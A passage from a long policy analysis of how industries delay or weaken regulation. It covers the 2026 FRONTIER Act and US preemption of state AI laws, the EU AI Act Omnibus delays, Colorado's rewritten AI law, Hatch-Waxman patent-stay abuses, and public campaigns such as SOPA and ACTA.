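Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, and their rules for deployers and users. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. A state might argue in court, however, that "new" covers only laws passed after the federal act.

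The bill would stop states from setting stricter rules, but on several points it is stricter than the existing state laws. It would make developers report any theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, even if nobody had been hurt, a requirement that California and New York dropped when they rewrote their bills. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that broke its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million for one violation, compared with $1 million in California.

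The bill classifies developers by their spending on AI development as well as their revenue. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI development over three years would count as large, though California and New York exempt it from most duties. A company with $600 million in revenue and only $500 million in such spending would escape duties that those states now impose.

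The bill's emergency orders, which have no equivalent in California or New York, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a fresh finding. Developers would get a hearing and a right to go to court. They would also gain some protection, because federal officials could not restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. The June draft did not include this power. Eight days after that draft came out, the administration used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, as Bullock recounted. A company that has been through that might well prefer a stricter law with a fixed procedure.

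The sponsors weakened one duty between the June draft and the July bill. The draft required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to have a verification organisation judge whether its precautions were good enough. The bill requires this only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Developers in the tier below get an annual audit of whether they comply.

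The verifiers would gain a guaranteed market and protection from lawsuits. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar lawsuits against a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few small firms would enter the business, since one catastrophe could cost many times what they are worth. But Bullock identified the fear of lawsuits as almost the only thing that would deter rubber-stamp audits in Illinois, where the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The federal bill would have to deter them through licensing instead, which depends heavily on whether the Commerce Department is willing to revoke a licence.

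The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but backed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less satisfied. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he objected that states would lose their powers immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to build. The July bill would override fewer state laws than the June draft, but it had no expiry date, so the preemption would be permanent unless Congress acted again.

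### The position in December 2026

No federal statute had displaced the state frontier laws by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Senators from both parties discussed a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and overridden state AI laws. The talks stalled before the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

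*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. In a new outline published on November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Trump could veto such a bill, and a floor would not give companies the single standard that both they and Trump have asked for.

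| Measure | What states would lose | Federal duty in its place | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Some broadband money; any law a court struck down | None | President Trump |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, outside verification | Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members |
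| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic-risk rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | The same kinds of duty in tiers, plus emergency orders | The same six members; Public Knowledge |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care; federal power to block models | Senators of both parties, without final agreement |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | A federal minimum | Trahan |

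### What a single rule would save, and what it could cost

Supporters of one national rule have a point about cost, because fifty separate state rules would hurt the challengers much more than the leaders. Suppose each state's frontier law cost a developer $2 million a year. If all fifty states passed one, the total would be $100 million a year, which is about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace but about 20% for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

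That forecast is about fifty different laws, but so far there are only three, and they are similar. Bullock described their transparency provisions as substantially identical, so a framework written for California will mostly work for New York and Illinois. At $2 million each, three laws would cost the smaller company 1.2% of its revenue, and probably less, because the second and third would need little new work. The savings today are small. They would grow if states imposed contradictory requirements, which only a ceiling could rule out. For instance, one state might require a developer to publish test results that another required it to keep secret.

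The states' rules are also not necessarily stronger than federal ones. Bullock cited xAI's safety framework as an example of a bare, general document that still complies with California's law. Under either House bill, the Commerce Department could set minimum requirements. It has more staff and expertise for this than any state agency, though in mid-2026 its secretary, Howard Lutnick, was not known for taking AI safety concerns seriously.

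The bigger drawback of a ceiling is that it blocks laws states have not yet passed. California's law was a first step, and Illinois added audits within a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state could not respond to an accident in 2028 by adding a reporting or audit duty for developers. Congress could, but so far it has found AI safety laws much harder to pass than the states have.

According to the bill's summary, officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would release companies from the law, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. The computing threshold could therefore become too lenient, as California's could. A state that tried to cover dangerous models below it would probably be sued on the grounds that only Congress could now regulate the subject.

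A floor avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide which state laws are more protective. An annual Illinois audit might be stricter than a federal audit every two years, or weaker if the federal auditor could examine more. Developers would have good reason to litigate each comparison. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by naming the state laws that survive, or by letting states add duties and shorten deadlines but not change definitions or forms. Companies would then keep much of the saving from uniform paperwork.

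The worst outcome for the public would be a bill that kept its ban on state laws but lost its duties on developers before it passed. SB 53 lost its audits before passage, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have already limited outside verification to the very largest developers. A member of Congress who accepts preemption in return for audits could guard against this by having the ban on state laws take effect only once the first licensed verifiers are at work.

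## Delay and erosion after a law has passed

A law can weaken after it passes even if nobody rewrites its main requirements. Legislators can postpone its start date. Standards bodies can fail to finish the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. Agencies can define the law's key terms narrowly or run short of money to enforce it, and companies can delay it with lawsuits. Each of these gives an industry that lost the vote another chance, usually with fewer people watching. Drug companies used such chances to gain much more from a 1984 patent law than Congress had intended.

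### The Hatch-Waxman bargain

A generic drug is a cheap copy of a brand-name medicine. Before 1984, a generic company could not start seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until the patents on the drug expired. Approval took years, so the brand-name company kept its monopoly long after its patents ended. Brand-name companies also complained that their patents ran down while the FDA reviewed their new drugs.

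The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gave something to both sides. Generic companies could now do their testing while the patents were in force. They could also rely on the brand-name company's evidence of safety, as Muris (2003), in *Testimony of The Honorable Timothy J. Muris*, told the Senate when he chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They only had to show that their copy was bioequivalent, meaning that it delivered the same drug to the body at about the same rate. Brand-name companies could win back part of the patent time they had lost during testing and review. They also gained an automatic pause on generic approval, which worked as follows:

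1. The brand-name company lists its patents on a drug in an FDA register known as the Orange Book.
2. A generic company that wants to sell before a listed patent expires must notify the brand-name company and explain why the patent is invalid or why its copy does not infringe it.
3. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days, the FDA cannot approve the generic for 30 months, unless the patent expires or the generic company wins in court sooner.

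A drug company could keep a rival off the market during a patent lawsuit just by filing the suit, while an ordinary patent owner has to persuade a judge that the suit will probably succeed.

The Hatch-Waxman Act made generics far more common. Their share of prescriptions rose from 19% in 1984 to more than 47% by 2002, according to the FTC's July 2002 study, *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration*. A single 30-month stay added little delay, because the FDA took about 25 and a half months on average to approve a generic that challenged a patent even when nobody sued, and trial courts took about as long to decide a patent case.

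### How companies stacked the stays

The extra delay came from patents that brand-name companies listed after a generic company had already applied. The generic company had to respond to the new patent, the brand-name company could sue again, and another 30-month delay began. The FTC subpoenaed company records and found that this had happened with 8 of the 104 drugs it studied, adding between 4 and 40 months of delay. Courts had ruled on the later patents for four of the eight drugs, and each time found the patent invalid or not infringed.

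The antidepressant Paxil shows how the stays added up. The patent on its basic active ingredient had expired before the FDA approved the drug in 1992, and the only patent listed in early 1998 covered a crystalline form of that ingredient. A generic company, Apotex, applied to sell a copy on March 31, 1998. GlaxoSmithKline, which made Paxil, then listed nine more patents and sued Apotex over four of them, in addition to its suit over the first. Counting from the start of the first stay:

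- Month 0 (about May 1998): the first stay begins.
- Month 17 (about October 1999): a suit over a newly listed patent starts a second stay.
- Month 30 (about November 2000): the first stay ends, but the FDA still cannot approve the generic.
- Month 35 (about April 2001): the last of the five stays begins.
- Month 65 (about October 2003): the last stay is due to end.

The later patents therefore added 35 months. Paxil's sales exceeded $1 billion a year, and at that rate the company sold at least $2.9 billion worth of the drug in those months. It would have kept some of those sales even with a generic on the market, but a patent lawsuit usually costs only a few million dollars.

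A generic rival to Biovail's blood-pressure drug Tiazac had won in court, and the first stay was about to end in early 2001. Biovail then acquired the rights to a new patent from another company and listed it, according to the FTC complaint that Muris described. That opened the way to another stay.

The FDA did not check whether a listed patent covered the drug, saying it lacked the resources and expertise. Courts had also held that generic companies could not sue to have a patent removed from the list. An AI regulator without technical staff would also have to take companies' reports on trust. New York's developer-funded AI office reduces this risk, although it still has to find people who understand the models.

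### Paying a rival to wait

Congress wanted generic companies to challenge weak patents, so the Act rewarded the first challenger with 180 days to sell the only generic. The FDA could not approve another generic until those 180 days had ended. If a brand-name company paid the first challenger to stay out, the 180 days might not begin, and the payment could keep every other generic off the market too.

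In one such case, the FTC alleged that Abbott paid Geneva Pharmaceuticals about $4.5 million a month to keep Geneva's generic version of Hytrin, a drug for high blood pressure and enlarged prostates, off the market. Abbott had projected that the generic would reduce its sales by more than $185 million in six months, or about $31 million a month. Both companies gained from the payments, while patients and insurers paid higher prices. Of the 20 final settlements in the FTC study, 14 could have delayed other generics when signed.

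Such deals continued after the study. U.S. PIRG's *Top Twenty Pay For Delay Drugs* (2013), a report by a consumer campaign group, describes how Cephalon paid more than $200 million to four generic companies, which then kept their versions of the sleep-disorder drug Provigil off the market until 2012. Experts had expected a generic in late 2005. If a brand-name drug cost $300 a month and a generic would have cost $30, a 17-month delay added $4,590 in spending, usually shared between the patient and a health plan.

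### Nineteen years to fix the stays, twenty-nine to reach the payments

The FDA limited repeated stays by regulation in June 2003, and the FTC later gave Paxil as an example of how the new rule had sped up generic competition. That December, Congress amended the statute to limit each generic application to one 30-month stay, based on patents listed before the generic company applied. Brand-name companies could still sue over later patents, so an inventor whose patent had simply taken a long time to issue still had a remedy. Congress also let a generic company that had been sued ask the court to correct the patent list, and it required drug companies to send certain settlements to the FTC.

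The payments lasted longer because several appeals courts had allowed them, provided the agreement did not keep the generic off the market after the patent expired. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that a large, unexplained payment can break antitrust law even while the patent is in force. But the Court refused to presume such payments illegal, so the FTC has to prove harm in each case. Teva, which had bought Cephalon, agreed in 2015 to pay $1.2 billion over Provigil, three years after generic versions had reached the market.

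The fix is incomplete because the FDA still does not check whether patents belong on the list. In 2023 the FTC challenged more than 100 listings, many of them for asthma inhalers.

Opponents of the abuse had two advantages that supporters of AI safety law mostly lack. Generic companies lost sales whenever a rival obtained an extra stay, which gave them a strong reason to sue and lobby. Hardly any company, apart from auditors, loses money when an AI safety duty starts late. The FTC could also force companies to hand over their records, which showed that a few suspicious cases were part of a pattern.

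### The EU AI Act's new dates

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, with duties that begin in stages. Its strictest rules for systems in ordinary use cover high-risk AI, which includes systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Companies that make these systems must manage the risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Under the original text, these duties would have begun on August 2, 2026 for the sensitive uses and a year later for products.

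In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. The European Commission responded that November by proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a larger package of changes to digital rules. More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the package as an attack on people's rights.

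The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it had confirmed that technical standards and other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. The European Parliament and national governments removed that condition and made those dates fixed. Companies could then plan for known dates, and slow work on the standards would no longer affect when the duties began. But the duties could not start earlier if the standards were ready sooner.

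According to the law firm Garrigues, the governments gave final approval on June 29, 2026, and the change took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. By then, companies that had prepared on time had spent money that their less diligent rivals saved.

| EU rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
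| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Two new bans on sexual images | No such rule | December 2, 2026 |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

Lawyers at DLA Piper described the result as neither a suspension of the Act nor a wholesale deregulation. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only given itself more time. Both are largely right about the text, since it still contains the high-risk duties.

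However, the delay will have a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk duties begin. Such a system comes under those duties only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus clarified that a company that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling copies with the same design afterwards.

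Suppose that in June 2027 a company starts selling private employers a program that ranks job applicants. Under the old dates, the program would have had to meet the high-risk rules from its first day on sale, but under the new ones it may never have to meet them if its design stays much the same. Most AI products change often, which will limit the benefit, but companies now have a reason to release products before December 2027 and to describe later changes as minor.

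The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in some respects. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, it banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent and for making child sexual abuse material, though it also simplified duties for smaller organisations. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that it gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Culpepper's theory of public attention fits the contrast between the quick ban and the delays elsewhere. Voters readily understood the harm from faked sexual images, and legislators banned the tools within months, but few voters would notice a 16-month delay to a rule on technical records.

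The next dispute is over which systems count as high-risk. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the question, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks in a sensitive field. The exemption would probably cover a program that sorts job applications by date, and would not cover one that ranks the applicants, but many products fall in between. If the Commission reads the exemption broadly, it will release companies from the high-risk duties without another vote in Parliament.

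### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Omnibus left most of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on schedule. These rules apply to developers such as OpenAI and Google. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act states the duties in broad terms and leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice.

The EU's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, and they took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil-society groups. Developers could argue for changes, but their agreement was not required, unlike that of the industries that negotiated American copyright law. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety.

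OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

The duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026. The Omnibus did not change the second date, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the Office's full enforcement role remained on track to begin then. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

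Legislators delayed the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose rules. The most charitable explanation is that developers of general-purpose models already had a detailed code to follow, while companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. Legislators may also have been responding to political pressure. The high-risk rules affected thousands of European companies, including some of the continent's largest employers, whereas most companies bound by the general-purpose rules are American and employ fewer voters and use fewer suppliers in Europe. Both explanations fit the dates, and the public record does not clearly favour one.

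The code is legally weaker than an official European standard. Regulators presume that a company following such a standard complies with the matching part of the Act. *AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's researchers, notes that the code does not carry this presumption and that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Once it does, developers will have another chance to influence what the duties mean in practice.

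### Colorado's AI law before its first day

Colorado's 2024 law was supposed to take effect in February 2026. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. When Governor Jared Polis signed the law, he publicly invited legislators to revise it, according to LexBlog. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that some technology companies warned that the law would deter firms from doing business in the state.

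In August 2025 Colorado legislators met in a special session but could agree only on a new start date for the law, June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued. It argued that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied companies equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

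Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed with xAI to pause the case while legislators rewrote the law. That spared the state from defending a law it was about to replace. But the resulting *Minute Order*, by magistrate judge Chung (2026), also covers the replacement. xAI need not request an injunction until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, and Weiser may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

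Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It applies from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The main changes favour companies:

- Companies no longer have a specific duty to prevent discrimination by their AI systems, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports. Older civil rights laws still apply.
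- They no longer have to write impact assessments or run risk-management programmes, according to a comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.
- For the first three years, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* explains.

People rejected with the help of an AI system still have the right to an explanation, to correct false data and to ask for human review. Those rights can help one applicant, but they are poorly suited to finding discrimination across thousands, because each person sees only their own case. The impact assessments would have required someone to look at the whole group. Individuals also cannot sue under the new law, EPIC noted, so only the attorney general can enforce it.

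The replacement left important details to rules that the attorney general must write, and the lobbying shifted to those rules. The law covers an AI system only if its output "materially influences" a decision. Under the draft rules of October 2026, the state would presume such influence if the person making the decision had reviewed the system's output about someone and reached a matching result. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence that its employee had reviewed the case independently.

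The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked Colorado to drop that test, arguing in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that it confuses correlation with causation. An experienced loan officer may agree with the software simply because both are right. The objection is fair, but without any presumption, a rejected applicant would have to show that the software had swayed the officer, and the lender holds nearly all the evidence. A rebuttable presumption would instead require the lender to show that the software had not.

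Technology companies, banks and other business groups also complained that they had little time left to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The public therefore had representatives at the rulemaking, which it often lacked when Congress wrote copyright law.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported that in late November the new law was still due to start on January 1 and its predecessor had never taken effect. But the start date will have little effect until the court rules. If Colorado adopted its final rules on December 31, xAI could wait until January 28 to ask for an injunction. Even if the judge refused it that same day, Weiser could act only on violations after February 11, and judges usually take weeks or months to decide. A company would never owe the state a penalty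 for breaking the law in the meantime.

### When a delay is justified

The EU had good reason to postpone the high-risk duties. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, two months after the duties were originally due to begin. Without standards, thousands of companies would have had to guess what the law required, and some would have had to redo the work later. Regulators would have struggled to tell whether a company that fell short had been careless or had just guessed wrong.

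But the missing standards did not justify also moving the cut-off for exempting older systems, which legislators could have kept at August 2026 while postponing the duties. A program first sold in June 2027 would then have had until December to comply, instead of escaping the high-risk rules for as long as its design stayed the same. The standards bodies also faced no obvious consequence for missing two deadlines. If most standards are still unfinished in late 2027, companies will ask for another postponement and can cite this one as a precedent.

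Colorado's attorney general has until the day the law takes effect to finish the rules, which could leave companies no time to prepare. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, or else a grace period before enforcement or staged start dates. Staged dates would delay the public's protections least. As Crenshaw proposed, the duties with the greatest effect could come first, beginning with human review. A person rejected with a computer's help could then ask for a human decision in 2027, while companies would have longer to meet obligations that need new record-keeping, such as tracing where a data broker got its information.

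## When the public side won against intellectual property industries

Between 2001 and 2012, loose alliances of patients, programmers and internet users defeated drug companies, software companies and film studios that had far more money in some major disputes over patents and copyright. Such alliances are unlikely under Olson's theory, since each member gains little and can leave the work to others. *The Access to Knowledge Mobilization and the New Politics of Intellectual Property* (Kapczynski, 2008) treats the early victories, including those over medicines and software patents, as a sign that the theory is incomplete.

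Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who had herself campaigned for cheaper medicines, argued that people have to work out what their interests are and who shares them. A farmer who may not save patented seed, a patient who cannot afford a patented drug and a programmer who fears a patent lawsuit have no obvious common cause. Activists gave them one by describing their problems as a lack of "access to knowledge", a technique sociologists call framing. Framing does not reduce the money or effort a campaign takes, but it can persuade people that they have more to gain or that they have a duty to help. Kapczynski noted that this is compatible with Olson's theory, since he conceded that it explained charitable lobbies and lost causes poorly.

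### AIDS medicines and the Doha Declaration

In the late 1990s, a year's treatment with patented AIDS drugs cost more than $10,000, and most people with the disease lived in poor countries. Campaigners wanted those countries to be free to issue compulsory licences, which would let generic companies copy the drugs without the patent owners' consent. TRIPS, the 1994 trade agreement on intellectual property, already allowed such licences. But the United States pressured governments that tried to use them, and nobody knew how a trade panel would rule.

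The coalition included AIDS activists, humanitarian groups such as Médecins Sans Frontières, and the governments of many developing countries. The generic drug industry was also on its side. In February 2001, the Indian generic company Cipla offered to sell Médecins Sans Frontières a year's treatment for $350, which made it hard to argue that the drugs were expensive to manufacture.

Two events in 2001 weakened the drug companies' position. In April, 39 of them dropped a lawsuit against a South African law meant to lower medicine prices, after activists had made the case notorious. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and politicians in September and October, US officials threatened to buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro unless the company cut its price. The United States could then hardly object if poorer countries made the same threat over AIDS drugs.

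On November 14, 2001, World Trade Organization ministers meeting in Doha declared by consensus that countries should interpret TRIPS in a way that supports their right to protect public health. They confirmed that each country could choose its own grounds for issuing compulsory licences, and they gave the poorest countries until 2016 to start protecting drug patents.

In *Using Ideas Strategically* (2004), the political scientists Susan Sell and Aseem Prakash compared this campaign with the companies' earlier one for TRIPS. They found that the two sides worked in similar ways. Each tied its demand to a crisis that governments already wanted to solve, with the companies pointing to America's industrial decline in the 1980s and the activists to AIDS.

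According to Kapczynski, the lowest price that patent-holding companies charged for the standard combination of drugs dropped by 95% within a few years, and generics became available in many developing countries at a 99% discount. The declaration was not the only cause, because Cipla made its offer nine months earlier, under an Indian law that did not yet allow patents on medicines themselves. Foreign aid also created a large new market for cheap drugs. The declaration probably helped mainly by making it safer for governments to buy them.

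### Europe's software patents

European patent law excludes computer programs "as such", but the European Patent Office had granted many software patents by treating the software as part of a technical process. In 2002 the European Commission proposed a directive to make the rules uniform. Microsoft, IBM, Nokia, SAP and Siemens supported it. Opponents feared it would bring in American-style software patents, which could let a large company sue a small one or a group of volunteers over a program they had written themselves.

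Programmers had been organising for several years by then. Leifeld and Haunss report in *Political discourse networks and the conflict over software patents in Europe* that an earlier Commission consultation had drawn 1,450 responses, 91% of them against software patents. In 1999 opponents founded a permanent group, the Foundation for a Free Information Infrastructure (FFII). Small software firms joined them, as did some companies whose business depended on open-source software, which anyone may use and change.

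Parliament amended the directive to rule out software patents, but the national governments removed nearly all of its amendments. When the text came back in 2005, Parliament could change or reject it only with an absolute majority, 367 of its 732 members. Otherwise the governments' version would become law. In June the legal affairs committee rejected most of the restrictions proposed by its rapporteur, the former French prime minister Michel Rocard. Support then grew, however, for 21 amendments that the campaigners backed.

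On July 6, 2005, Parliament rejected the directive by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions. Rocard had told members that the house was split fifty-fifty, according to the European Parliament's *Patent law* (2005), but each side preferred no directive to the risk of the other side's version. eWeek's *EU Rejects Controversial Software Patents Proposal* (2005) quotes Hartmut Pilch of FFII as saying that big business could only choose between rejection and the 21 amendments, "so they chose rejection".

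The industry was pleased too. EICTA, a trade group whose members included Microsoft and IBM, called the vote "a wise decision" that had avoided a narrower patent law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Patents Directive killed by European Parliament*. Patent offices continued to grant patents on computerised inventions, as Managing IP's *EU software patent law ambitions finally over* had predicted. The programmers had stopped a law that would have made software patents more secure, but they failed to get a ban on those patents.

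Leifeld and Haunss tried to explain how the weaker side had done so well. They coded 338 statements in 124 newspaper articles from four countries and found that the opponents' arguments fitted together better. The opponents also dominated key economic arguments, which business usually expects to win. The study is good evidence about the public debate, but it does not show whether the arguments changed any votes. Leifeld and Haunss did not measure each side's resources, and they acknowledged that the €4 million the software industry spent late in the campaign may have saved it from an outright ban.

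### The website blackout of January 2012

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the US House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate targeted foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. As introduced, they would have let the Justice Department obtain court orders requiring search engines, payment companies and internet providers to cut off these sites. Film studios, record companies, the US Chamber of Commerce and senior members of both parties supported the bills. Opponents argued that the orders would block lawful speech and damage the internet's addressing system.

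*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) traced the fight through 9,757 online stories, beginning with an earlier version of the bills in September 2010. For more than a year, the opposition consisted mainly of technology news sites, bloggers and campaign groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Reddit, Wikipedia, Google and other large organisations became heavily involved only in mid-November 2011. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia blacked out its English pages for a day, many other sites joined the protest, and several million people phoned or emailed Congress.

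ProPublica's *SOPA Opera Update* recorded the positions of members of both chambers before and after:

| Position on the bills | Start of January 18 | Early on January 19 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 80 | 65 |
| Against | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning against | No such category | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

The number of members against or leaning against the bills rose by 111, while the number of supporters fell by only 15, so at least 96 of the new opponents had not previously taken a public position. The blackout made silence riskier than opposition for members who had probably given the bills little thought. The figures are approximate, because ProPublica relied partly on readers' reports and had to interpret some ambiguous statements.

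On the evening of January 19, opponents outnumbered supporters by 100 to 26 in the House, but supporters still led by 37 to 22 in the Senate, according to Neowin's *SOPA opposition in Congress grows to 122 members*. PIPA needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and it was in trouble before the protest had ended. The New York Times reported on the day of the protest that "no one expects it to get 60 votes", as Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) noted. The White House had criticised the bills four days before the protest. On January 20 the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, called off a vote planned for the following week, the House sponsor shelved SOPA, and neither chamber ever voted on its bill.

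### Did the public win, or did Google?

Benkler and colleagues favoured the view that the internet had given the public a new kind of political power. Some observers instead saw an ordinary contest between industries, in which Google and Facebook had finally learned to lobby. SOPA's opponents had worked out their arguments and tested their tactics long before the largest companies joined them. One Reddit user's post started a boycott of Go Daddy, a company that sells web addresses and had supported SOPA. Other sites linked to the technology news site Techdirt 337 times, to the EFF 315 times and to Wikipedia 275 times, but to Google only 64 times.

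Links show which sites other writers cited, which is a poor measure of influence on a senator. Yochai Benkler and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not detect private meetings, phone calls and emails, where a company's lobbyists do much of their work. Benkler had also argued since the 1990s that the internet would widen political participation, so the finding supported a view he already held. Critics add that many protesters were misinformed. The Benton Institute's *The SOPA Paradox* called a good deal of the opposition "sophistry" and pointed out that an amended version of SOPA had several legal safeguards.

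In 1998 telephone and internet companies dropped their objections to Hollywood's bill once they had their safe harbour, and the public got little. In 2012 the studios could have offered Google a similar exemption, but that would not have satisfied Wikipedia's editors or the millions of people who had contacted Congress. Google's money and its home page probably made the protest much larger, and without them the bills might have passed in a milder form. But the public's involvement made it harder for the two industries to make a deal.

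### The defeat of ACTA

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was meant to set stricter international standards for enforcing copyrights and trademarks. The United States, the European Union, Japan and several other governments negotiated it outside both WIPO and the World Trade Organization, and kept most of the drafts secret. *Copyright Policymaking as Procedural Democratic Process* (Bridy, 2012) discusses these closed negotiations alongside the public fight over SOPA and PIPA. The secrecy hurt ACTA's supporters because people who had seen only leaked drafts had little reason to trust the final text, even though negotiators had removed some of the harshest internet provisions from it.

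The EU and 22 of its member states signed ACTA on January 26, 2012, eight days after the American blackout. Kader Arif, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the treaty, resigned from that role in protest. Protests had already begun in Poland and soon spread to cities across Europe. Digital rights groups supplied the legal analysis, and about 2.8 million people signed a petition. The Polish government suspended ratification in early February, which showed other politicians that they could back out too.

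The European Parliament could accept or reject ACTA but not amend it, so negotiators could not win over doubtful members by softening a clause. On July 4, 2012, Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. *Enforcement vs. access* credits civil-society protest with both the rejection and the treaty's failure internationally. ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

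### The extension that nobody requested

The 1998 extension kept works from 1923 under copyright until the end of 2018. As late as 2013, one journalist thought a new lobbying push was "almost inevitable", but Rosen recounts that it never came. The 1923 works entered the public domain on January 1, 2019, without any campaign, bill or vote.

The opponents of longer copyright were much stronger than in 1998. The lawsuit against the 1998 Act had made the subject familiar, and groups such as Creative Commons had grown out of the same movement. After SOPA, any member of Congress who sponsored another extension could expect a flood of calls. Technology companies, which had become far richer than the studios, might also have joined the opposition. In April 2024, Google's parent company was worth about ten times as much as Disney.

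Rosen's simpler explanation is that copyright owners no longer cared much about the length of the term. They had become more concerned with online piracy and the section 512 safe harbour. When the Copyright Office asked for comments on that section, it received more than 92,000. Europe had also not lengthened its own term again, so copyright owners could no longer use the best argument for the 1998 extension.

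Both explanations are plausible, and fear of a public fight may have helped make the copyright term a lower priority for owners. But 2019 is weak evidence that the public can beat an industry, because the industry did not try to win.

### How the same tactics failed in 2019

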